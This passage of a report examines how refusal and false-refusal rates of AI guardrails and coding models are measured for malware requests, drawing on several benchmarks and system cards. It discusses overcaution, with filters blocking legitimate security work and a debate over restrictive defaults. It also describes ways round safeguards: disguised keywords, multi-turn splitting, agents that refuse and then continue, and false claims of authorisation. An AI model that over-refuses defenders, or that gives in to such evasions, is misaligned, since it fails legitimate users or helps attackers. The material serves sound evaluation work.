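| Public prompts | 90% | 40% |
| New prompts | 87% | 36% |

Here novelty accounts for a drop of three or four points and the setting for about 50. A tester who compared only the public direct requests with the new professional ones would find a gap of 54 points and might blame contamination. If contamination were the main cause, the large drop would be between the rows. CIRCLE's comparison of direct and indirect prompts has the same weakness.

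Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, used a matched design for rewording. They gave 15 models the same 100 harmful prompts before and after various changes, along with 100 harmless prompts as a control. LlamaGuard-3-8B missed 1% of the originals. When only the most effective version of each prompt counted, it missed 20% with typos and 30% with disguised keywords, such as words with their vowels removed. (It missed 78% of Young's harmful prompts, so its results depend heavily on the test set.)

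IBM's Granite Guardian models seemed to cope well with the changes, but they also flagged many harmless prompts that had been changed in the same way. They had apparently learned to flag odd-looking text. The harmless prompts were essential for revealing this, because with only harmful prompts it would have looked like robustness.

### Hidden test sets

Keeping prompts private makes it harder for developers to train on them. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, did this with BELLS, a test of filters and of general language models used as filters. They publish samples and give the full set only to researchers who ask for it. BELLS has 30 plainly worded harmful prompts in each of eleven categories, including one for malware and hacking:

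| System | Malware and hacking prompts detected |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 96.7% |
| NeMo | 93.3% |
| Lakera | 90.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 80.0% |
| LangKit | 53.3% |
| Prompt Guard | 6.7% |
| LLM Guard | 0.0% |

Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that asking a general model whether a prompt is harmful works better than most specialised filters. The lowest-scoring systems mainly look for jailbreaks, so they may still do their intended job even if they miss a plain request for malware. But a developer who installs one of them as the only filter gets almost no protection from such requests. Most of the tests took place in early 2025, and the products have changed since. The results for Lakera and Llama Guard 4 differ by only three prompts.

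Mariaccia and colleagues took many of the harmful prompts in BELLS from public sources, including JailbreakBench, so a model could have seen those prompts even though the collection is hidden. Testing a hosted model also sends the prompts to the company that runs it. A hidden set stays out of training data longer if the testers write the prompts themselves, get the provider to agree not to keep them, and replace some of them regularly.

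### Leaving out a whole source

A developer can also test for overfitting during training. Normally, developers train a classifier on part of each prompt collection and test it on the rest. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, instead trained on all but one collection, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each collection. The 18 collections contained about 105,000 harmful and harmless prompts in total, and the classifiers read a language model's internal activations.

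Fomin measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. With Llama 3.1 8B, AUC fell from 0.996 under the usual method to 0.912 when the classifier was trained without data from the collection being tested, so the share of harmful-harmless pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from about 0.4% to 8.8%. Across six collections with their own official test prompts, accuracy fell by 1 to 25 points.

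The usual method also tests the classifier on prompts it hasn't trained on, but the score can still be inflated because the classifier may learn to recognise which collection a prompt came from. Another classifier that Fomin trained identified a prompt's collection 96.6% of the time, and many collections were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so recognising the collection often revealed whether the prompt was harmful. Something similar could have happened with Qwen3Guard if its training data resembled the public prompts without containing them.

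Leaving a source out of the training data has limits too. The tester has to control that data, which outsiders seldom do for a commercial guardrail. The underlying language model may already have seen the public prompts, even if the classifier wasn't trained on them. And if two collections share a method, as RMCBench and MCGTest partly do, the training data will still contain much of the style of the one left out. Fomin adds that a small gap doesn't show how well the classifier handles attackers who adapt to it.

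A related design leaves one category of malware out of training. In *MoCHA*, Wahed, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained nine coding models to refuse malicious requests, using every malware category in their test set except logic bombs, which do damage at a set time or after a set event. The average refusal rate rose from 27.5% to 55.2% on a test of familiar categories and from 17.1% to 40.0% on logic bombs (averages calculated from the published results). Most of the improvement therefore carried over to logic bombs.

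The same process generated the prompts in both groups, so the models were tested on a new subject but in a familiar style. Logic-bomb requests from an unrelated team would be a stronger test. Scores on ordinary programming tests barely changed, but those tests don't measure whether the models had become more likely to refuse legitimate security work.

### When the unit is a conversation

Wahed and colleagues also found that most coding models refuse malicious requests much less often when the requests are spread over a conversation. To measure this, testers have to decide which refusals count.

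Suppose a user sends five messages in a conversation, and the harmful purpose becomes clear only in the fourth. The model helps with the first three, refuses the fourth and answers the fifth.

| What the tester counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of messages refused | 20% |
| Any refusal during the conversation | Refused |
| Response to the last message | Answered |
| Whether the user ended up with working malware | Depends on what the answers contained |

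A refusal can also come too early or too late. Refusing the first message, before anything suggests harm, is a false refusal if the user is an ordinary programmer. Refusing the fifth message does little good if the first four answers already gave the user everything they need. A tester can mark the earliest message at which refusing is reasonable and the last at which it still prevents harm. Wahed and colleagues provide a starting point by rating each message on a four-step scale for how suspicious the conversation has become.

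Refusal rates per message and per conversation aren't comparable. If a model always helps with the first three messages and has an independent 50% chance of refusing each of the last two, it refuses 20% of messages on average. But it refuses at least once in

$$1 - 0.5^2 = 75\%$$

of conversations. Neither figure can stand next to a refusal rate for single prompts without an explanation, because a conversation gives the model several chances to refuse and several chances to help.

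For most purposes, one conversation should count as one trial, because its messages share a purpose and each response depends on earlier ones. If a tester treats 200 conversations of five messages each as 1,000 independent trials, the margin of error could be too small by a factor of up to $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2.

In a scripted conversation, the user's messages are written in advance, so if the model refuses the second message, the third may no longer make sense or may sound as though the refusal never happened. Ending the test at the first refusal avoids this, but doesn't measure what happens when a user keeps trying. A simulated user can respond to what the model says, but the conversation then differs between models, and the result depends partly on how persistent the simulated user is.

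### When the unit is an agent's run

Saha and colleagues found that most models they tested produced harmful code more often as code agents than when prompted directly. One reason was that the models sometimes refused early in a run but wrote the harmful code in later steps.

A test that stops at the first refusal would count a run as safe even if the agent later continued with the task, so the tester needs to judge the whole run by the final state of the files and the machine. Recording when the model first refused and whether it later continued is still useful for deciding what to fix. An agent that never refuses needs to get better at recognizing harmful tasks, while one that refuses and then continues needs a way to maintain its refusals.

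Some runs end without either a refusal or a program. GPT-4.1 produced harmful code for 34.1% of openly malicious requests when prompted directly, but for only 15.0% as an agent. Saha and colleagues explain that the agent often asked for clarification, and the automated test had nobody to reply. The lower figure may therefore reflect the missing user more than the model's caution. A run that reaches its step limit (100 in this study) is also ambiguous, because with more time the agent might have finished the malware or refused. Tests need to count clarification requests and runs that reach the limit separately from refusals and completed programs.

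The agent software affects how often requests are refused. An agent called SWE-Agent complied with 33.75% of the openly malicious requests and one called OpenHands with 15.00%, though both used GPT-4.1. Anyone publishing a rate should name both the model and the agent software.

### Which layer stopped it?

A run can end because the model declines, a guardrail model blocks a message, the agent software denies permission for a command, or the container cuts off the network. All of these may prevent harm, but only the first is the model's refusal. These causes can be hard to separate, because the agent's instructions can affect how often the model complies. When Saha and colleagues added a safety check to the agent's standing instructions without changing the models' weights, compliance fell by about 19 to 43 points for four of five models and hardly changed for the fifth.

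A model can also answer prompts that it classifies as harmful. Mariaccia and colleagues asked models to classify prompts and, separately, to respond to them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the prompts it had classified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. Using such a model to filter its own prompts could stop requests that it recognises as harmful but doesn't refuse.

When one layer stops a run, the tester can't see what the later layers would have done. Suppose a guardrail model stops 60 of 100 malicious runs at the first step, the language model refuses 20 of the rest, and 20 produce malware. These results don't show how many of the 100 tasks the language model would refuse on its own. A refusal rate of 20% counts the 60 runs it never received as failures to refuse, and its 50% rate on the remaining 40 can't be applied to all 100 because the guardrail model probably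 removed the most obvious cases. The tester has to run the same tasks again with the guardrail model switched off. If the language model then refuses 70 of the 100, the guardrail model prevented ten cases of malware, although it stopped 60 runs.

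## How do developers tell attackers from defenders in their tests?

A program that refused every message would score 100% on any set that contains only malicious requests, so testers also need requests that a good system should answer. For harmful code, the most informative of these come from defenders, the people who fix security flaws, study captured malware or attack their own employer's network to find its weak points. Defenders use much the same vocabulary as attackers and sometimes need the same programs.

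A model can achieve a high refusal rate on malicious requests by refusing everything. A quick check for this is to subtract the false refusal rate, which is the share of legitimate requests refused. A system that refuses everything gets 100 − 100 = 0 points, and so does one that refuses nothing. On Anthropic's Claude Code test, Mythos 5.1 gets about 89 points (90.3 − 1.6) and Opus 5 about 83 (83.6 − 0.3). The subtraction treats answering a malicious request and refusing a legitimate one as equally bad, so it is a poor way to rank models that pass the check.

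### Choosing the legitimate requests

A model's false refusal rate depends on how closely the legitimate requests in the test resemble malicious ones. A model that answers every question about spreadsheets may still refuse a third of the questions about network scanning.

CyberSecEval 2 includes borderline requests that sound as if they could help an attack but are legitimate. Bhatt and colleagues compared how often models declined these with how often they helped with real attack requests. They found that many models could answer borderline requests and still refuse most unsafe ones, so refusing attackers does not have to mean refusing many defenders. They ran these tests in 2024, on models that are now out of date.

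JailbreakBench pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject, so testers can spot a filter that reacts only to the subject, because it blocks both. But only about ten of the harmless requests concern malware and hacking. Even if a system answered all ten, its true rate of wrongly refusing such requests could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

Some studies of malicious code take their legitimate requests from tests that aren't about security. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) present a way to keep coding models refusing malicious requests after customers retrain them on their own data. They measured harmful help on cybersecurity prompts, including RMCBench and MalwareBench. For false refusals, they used XSTest, a general test of harmless requests, and found an average rate of 2.73%. This low rate is reassuring about everyday use,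 but a model could do well on XSTest and still refuse a malware analyst's legitimate requests.

### Harmless code on three cloud platforms

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* is one of the few published comparisons that include harmless code. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor that promotes its own products for protecting AI systems in the same article. Unit 42 tested the built-in filters of three large, unnamed cloud platforms and finished before 10 March 2025. It set every filter to its strictest level and used the same language model with all three.

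The 1,000 harmless prompts came mainly from four collections, covering Python code, maths problems, short factual questions and image descriptions. The 123 malicious prompts were jailbreaks from JailbreakBench that had already worked in earlier tests. These are the results for the filters that read the user's prompt:

| | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious prompts blocked, of 123 | 65 | 112 | 114 |
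| Harmless prompts blocked, of 1,000 | 1 | 6 | 131 |
| Code reviews among the harmless prompts blocked | 1 | 6 | 25 |
| Maths questions among the harmless prompts blocked | 0 | 0 | 95 |

Unit 42 concludes that all three platforms are prone to misclassifying code reviews. The evidence is weak for Platforms 1 and 2, which together misclassified only seven. On Platform 3, maths questions made up 73% of the false alarms and code reviews 19%. Unit 42 does not say how many of the 1,000 prompts were code reviews, but if the four collections supplied equal numbers of prompts, Platform 3 blocked about 10% of the code reviews and 38% of the maths questions.

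The code in the published example turns complex data into a two- or three-dimensional picture and has nothing to do with security. The study shows that filters can wrongly flag ordinary programming, but it provides no direct evidence about defenders. Defenders' requests mention exploits and malware by name, so they probably trigger more false alarms.

Platform 3 caught two more malicious prompts than Platform 2 but also blocked 125 more harmless ones, which looks like a poor trade-off. It looks even worse because the language model refused 109 of the 123 malicious prompts without the filters, so the filters could have prevented harmful answers to at most 14.

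Some of the published figures conflict. Platform 1 is reported as blocking 65 prompts and missing 51, which leaves seven unaccounted for, and Platform 3's false alarm rate appears as both 13.1% and 14.0%. Neither discrepancy changes the comparison much. A bigger weakness is that the platforms are anonymous, so nobody else can repeat the test or check whether the products have improved.

### When most alarms are false

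Malicious prompts may make up a tenth or a half of a test set, but their share is probably much smaller in a product. If a guardrail's error rates stay the same, a larger share of its alarms will therefore be false in the product than in the test.

Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 95% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are malicious and the filter catches 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 legitimate ones. The share of alarms that are right is

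$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} = \frac{95}{5{,}090} \approx 1.9\%.$$

About 98% of the people this filter stops have done nothing wrong. The same arithmetic with Unit 42's results gives very different figures for the three platforms:

| Filter | Malicious requests caught per 100,000 | Legitimate requests flagged per 100,000 | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
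| Worked example | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| Platform 1 | 53 | 100 | 35% |
| Platform 2 | 91 | 599 | 13% |
| Platform 3 | 93 | 13,087 | 0.7% |

The 35% share of correct alarms for Platform 1 is based on a single false alarm in 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for that false alarm rate runs from about 0.003% to 0.56%, so the share of correct alarms could be anywhere from 9% to 95%.

The filter in the worked example would need a false alarm rate below about 0.1% for half of its alarms to be correct. To demonstrate such a rate with 95% confidence, a tester would have to send more than 3,000 independent legitimate requests without a single false alarm. JailbreakBench has 100 harmless requests and Anthropic's Claude Code test has 61, so both are too small to demonstrate it.

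A developer can make a larger share of alarms correct by filtering traffic first, as Anthropic does with the two-stage classifiers on Fable. Suppose a first stage forwards all 100 malicious requests but only 1,900 legitimate ones. If the second stage still catches 95% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate ones, it raises 95 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so half its alarms are correct. The total number of false alarms falls by 98%, but the remaining ones all affect people doing security work, because the 1,900 legitimate requests are the ones that resemble it. A 5% error rate is also optimistic for these requests, since the first stage has removed the easy cases.

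Base rates also affect what we can learn from a count of blocked requests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) covers the November release of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and about 55% fewer requests overall. It also says the safeguards are as robust as before.

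In the worked example, a filter that stopped catching attackers altogether would raise only 2% fewer alarms. If Fable's traffic is similar, most of a 60% fall must come from blocking legitimate users less often. For the same reason, the number of blocks is almost no evidence of whether the filter still catches attackers. BusinessToday's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes the 55% as a fall in "unnecessary" blocks, but Help Net Security's figure covers all blocks. To count only the unnecessary ones, someone would have to judge which blocks were unnecessary.

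### What Anthropic measures

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 contains several tests of malicious requests and legitimate work. They differ in size and in which safeguards were on:

| Test | Size given in the text | Production safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, malicious requests | 61, ten runs each | Off | 90.3% refused |
| Claude Code, legitimate requests | 61, ten runs each | Off | 98.4% helped |
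| Malicious tasks for an agent operating a computer | 112 | Off | 85.7% refused |
| Harmful requests in 16 policy areas | None | Off | 94.67% without harmful help |
| Harmless requests in the same areas | None | Off | 0% refused |
| Cyber-harmful exchanges | None | On | Classifiers at the test's ceiling |
| Defensive coding in real traffic | None | On | Fewer blocks than Fable 5, more than Opus 5 |

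The text gives no sample size for either test with the classifiers on, though those tests come closest to what a Fable customer would experience. A reader can calculate a confidence interval for the 61 malicious requests, but not for the defensive coding that Fable blocked.

Even the counts that Anthropic publishes are mostly too small for fine comparisons. The model that scored 98.4% on the 61 legitimate requests could have failed just one of them, in all ten runs. Opus 5 scored 99.7%, or about two failures in 610 runs. A single request could therefore account for the gap between the two models.

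The gap between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 is larger, and Sonnet 5, the stricter model, helps with fewer legitimate requests. Suppose a company receives 10,000 security-related requests, of which 100 are malicious, and the published rates apply. Opus 5 (83.6% of malicious requests refused, 99.7% of legitimate ones helped) would help with about 16 malicious requests and fail to help with about 30 legitimate ones. Sonnet 5 (90.7% and 96.9%) would help with about nine malicious requests and fail to help with about 307 legitimate ones. Switching from Opus 5 to Sonnet 5 would therefore stop about seven more malicious requests but also about 277 more legitimate ones, or about 39 for each malicious request stopped. The switch might be worthwhile if the seven were ransomware attacks on hospitals, but not if they were clumsy attempts at adware.

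A model can also be made stricter with few extra false refusals. On the general tests, Anthropic compared the bare model with the same model on claude.ai, its consumer product, which adds standing instructions for handling risky subjects. Those instructions cut failures on harmful requests from 5.33% to 0.47%, while false refusals rose from 0% to 0.34%. The legitimate requests in that test covered all 16 areas, so the trade-off may be less favourable for security work alone.

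#### Real work, sorted by a model

For the defensive coding test, Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. These included secure coding, fixing known flaws and responding to break-ins. Real sessions are likely to be more representative than prompts invented by a tester.

Selecting only purely defensive sessions probably makes the test easier by leaving out much of the work that people disagree about. For example, a tester who writes an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious is doing legitimate work, but the session may not count as purely defensive because it contains an exploit. And if the model that sorts the sessions applies the same policy as the classifiers, legitimate work that the policy wrongly prohibits will never be counted as a false alarm.

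Anthropic also moved that line with Fable 5.1, which lets any user look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. It blocks the same search in compiled binaries, the form in which most software reaches its users, because attackers more often lack the source. Anthropic accepts that some people have innocent reasons to search a binary. Malware analysts, for example, rarely have the source code of the programs they study.

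#### "Dual-use" with two meanings

In the Claude Code test, "dual-use" requests are ones the model should help with, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities. In another test in the same document, the security firm Gray Swan used an automated attacker to try to get useful answers from Fable 5.1 to 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. The attacker succeeded on two dual-use questions and no harmful ones. Both answers count as failures because the test was of the safeguards.

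Both labels are reasonable, because the Claude Code test measures the model's training and the Gray Swan test measures the public product. But a reader who sees that the model helped with 98.4% of "dual-use and benign" requests could easily expect Fable to do the same. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2's classifiers block penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system). If Fable 5.1's classifiers do too, Fable 5.1 would route some of those 61 legitimate requests to Opus 4.8. The user would still get an answer from an older model, so whether this counts as a false refusal depends on the tester's rule.

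#### Newer releases

Anthropic published the Opus 5.5 system card three weeks after Fable 5.1's. Without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, and refused malicious requests least often. If the comparison included Opus 5 and the Claude Code test had not changed, Opus 5.5 refused less than 83.6% of that test's malicious requests.

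According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks sent to Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8. Attackers and defenders therefore seldom encounter Opus 5.5's own training. Anthropic calls this a temporarily wider safety margin while it works on reducing false alarms. Opus 5.5 looks like a step backwards on refusal rate alone, but trained refusal seems to provide less of the protection than it used to, which makes tests that switch off all other safeguards less informative about the product.

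### The right answer depends on who asks

Most test sets attach one correct response to each prompt. Anthropic's policy makes that impossible for some prompts, because the correct response also depends on the user's level of access:

| Kind of request | General user | Verified user |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive work, such as fixing known flaws | Help | Help |
| High-risk dual-use work, such as writing exploits | Block | Help |
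| Prohibited uses | Block | Block |

Suppose a test set has 40 defensive requests, 40 high-risk dual-use requests and 20 prohibited ones. A system that follows Anthropic's policy perfectly refuses the dual-use and prohibited requests from a general user, but only the prohibited ones from a verified user. If the tester labels the dual-use requests as harmful, the system gets a refusal rate of only 33% with the verified user (20 of 60 harmful requests). If the tester labels them as legitimate, it gets a false refusal rate of 50% with the general user (40 of 80 legitimate requests).

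OpenAI also gives users different levels of access. The public GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests that selected testers are allowed to make, and only chosen customers can use GPT-6 Cyber. An outside tester with an ordinary account can test only what the public can use, so they can't check whether GPT-6 Cyber refuses requests that should be denied even to verified users.

Organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programs that Anthropic recently expanded, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Help Net Security reports that any Claude Enterprise customer can also use the model without joining the cyber program, through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities. This second route restricts the task more than the user, because customers can use the stronger model to find vulnerabilities but don't get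 open-ended access for writing exploits.

#### What a prompt can't show

If an attacker and a defender send exactly the same text, a guardrail that sees only the text must treat them alike. On such requests, its refusal rate for attackers equals its false refusal rate for defenders, however good the guardrail is. More training data won't fix that, so the developer needs other information, such as who holds the account or who owns the target.

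A claim of permission in a prompt does little to separate defenders from attackers, because anyone can type one. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) mentions a case from August in which hackers convinced the coding agent Cursor that a break-in was only a simulation, and used it to attack seven companies. The article gives no details, so the case illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. A low false refusal rate may partly reflect this trait, since a model that accepts such claims more readily will refuse fewer honest professionals.

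Verification is stronger evidence than a statement in a prompt, but it establishes who applied for access, not what each request is for. An employee of a vetted firm can misuse an account, and a criminal can steal one. By default, OpenAI requires GPT-6 Cyber requests to come from approved networks, which makes a stolen password less useful but doesn't prevent misuse by a dishonest employee.

A test that judges requests one at a time can also miss an exploit built over several requests. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm under contract to Anthropic, sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours and got no working exploit from it alone. The firm reported 11 possible failures. Anthropic concluded that in ten of them, its policy allowed each request taken separately. Four of those ten ended in a working exploit with the help of a weaker model. A test that labels single requests would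 find no failures by Fable in any of the ten sessions.

### The dispute over restrictive defaults

Whether to block a type of request by default is a decision under uncertainty. Let $p$ be the share of people sending it who are attackers, $H$ the extra harm if the system helps an attacker, and $B$ the benefit lost if it turns away a defender. Blocking does better on average when

$$pH > (1-p)B, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{B}{B+H}.$$

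If helping one attacker does 99 times as much harm as turning away one defender, blocking a request is worthwhile once more than 1% of the people who send it are attackers. At 2%, the filter would turn away 49 defenders for every attacker, so blocking can be the right choice even when nearly all the alarms are wrong. But if helping an attacker did less than twice as much harm as turning away a defender, a filter that was right in a third of its alarms would do more harm than good.

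The case for restriction starts with $H$. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced working attacks in 98% of attempts on Anthropic's Firefox test, so an attacker with free use of it would gain a great deal. Anthropic cites such capabilities as its reason for a wide margin. Attackers have also tried to use Claude in real operations. Anthropic's *Security* page lists a September 2026 report on those that the company disrupted over the previous eight months.

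Supporters can add that $B$ is small under the current design, because requests blocked on Fable go to Opus 4.8, which still responds. Defensive work also stays open to everyone, and professionals can apply for broader access. Anthropic aims its blocks at skills that help attackers more than defenders, which should keep $p$ and $H$ high for the requests it stops.

Security researchers have good grounds to dispute the estimate of $B$. Penetration testing is an ordinary job, and a working exploit often persuades a software company to fix a flaw. The gap between models is also large enough to matter. In Anthropic's own test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with safeguards off, rediscovered 81.3%. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in finding Firefox's flaws. Anthropic had worked closely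 with his team, so he may not be impartial, but his claim still implies that a defender who gets Opus 4.8 instead has less help finding flaws.

Verification spreads that loss unevenly. A bank's security department can fill in an application and wait. An independent researcher, a student or a volunteer who maintains free software may have no organisation to vouch for them. Someone responding to a break-in at night has no time to apply. Attackers can turn to other models with weaker safeguards. If those models are nearly as good, $H$ is small, because $H$ includes only the harm that a refusal would have prevented.

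Anthropic has also tried giving defenders a less dangerous model with looser filters. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator thezvi notes that Opus 5's classifiers trigger 85% less often than Fable's, partly because Anthropic avoided training the model on cyber tasks. He thinks this approach gains time and gives defenders a better tool, but won't work for long. The release of Opus 5.5 two months later, with its wider margin, suggests he was right that it wouldn't last.

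Fable 5.2 provides the best evidence on the size of the margin. If Anthropic cut cybersecurity blocks by about 60% without weakening the safeguards, more than half of Fable 5.1's blocks on similar traffic added no protection that Anthropic could measure. That supports the complaint that the default was too strict, but it doesn't show that helping with exploits by default would have been safe. The figure comes from Anthropic's own early testing, and the mix of users may have changed between versions.

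For exploit writing, a restrictive default seems reasonable as long as the restricted model is much stronger than the alternatives open to attackers. The case is weaker for malware analysis and other work on binaries, where many users may be defenders. Anthropic could test this on its own records by counting how many requests its classifiers blocked from applicants who later passed verification, back when they were using ordinary accounts. The rate would be too high for defenders in general, since the people who apply are probably those who were blocked most, but it would come from people whose identity someone had checked.
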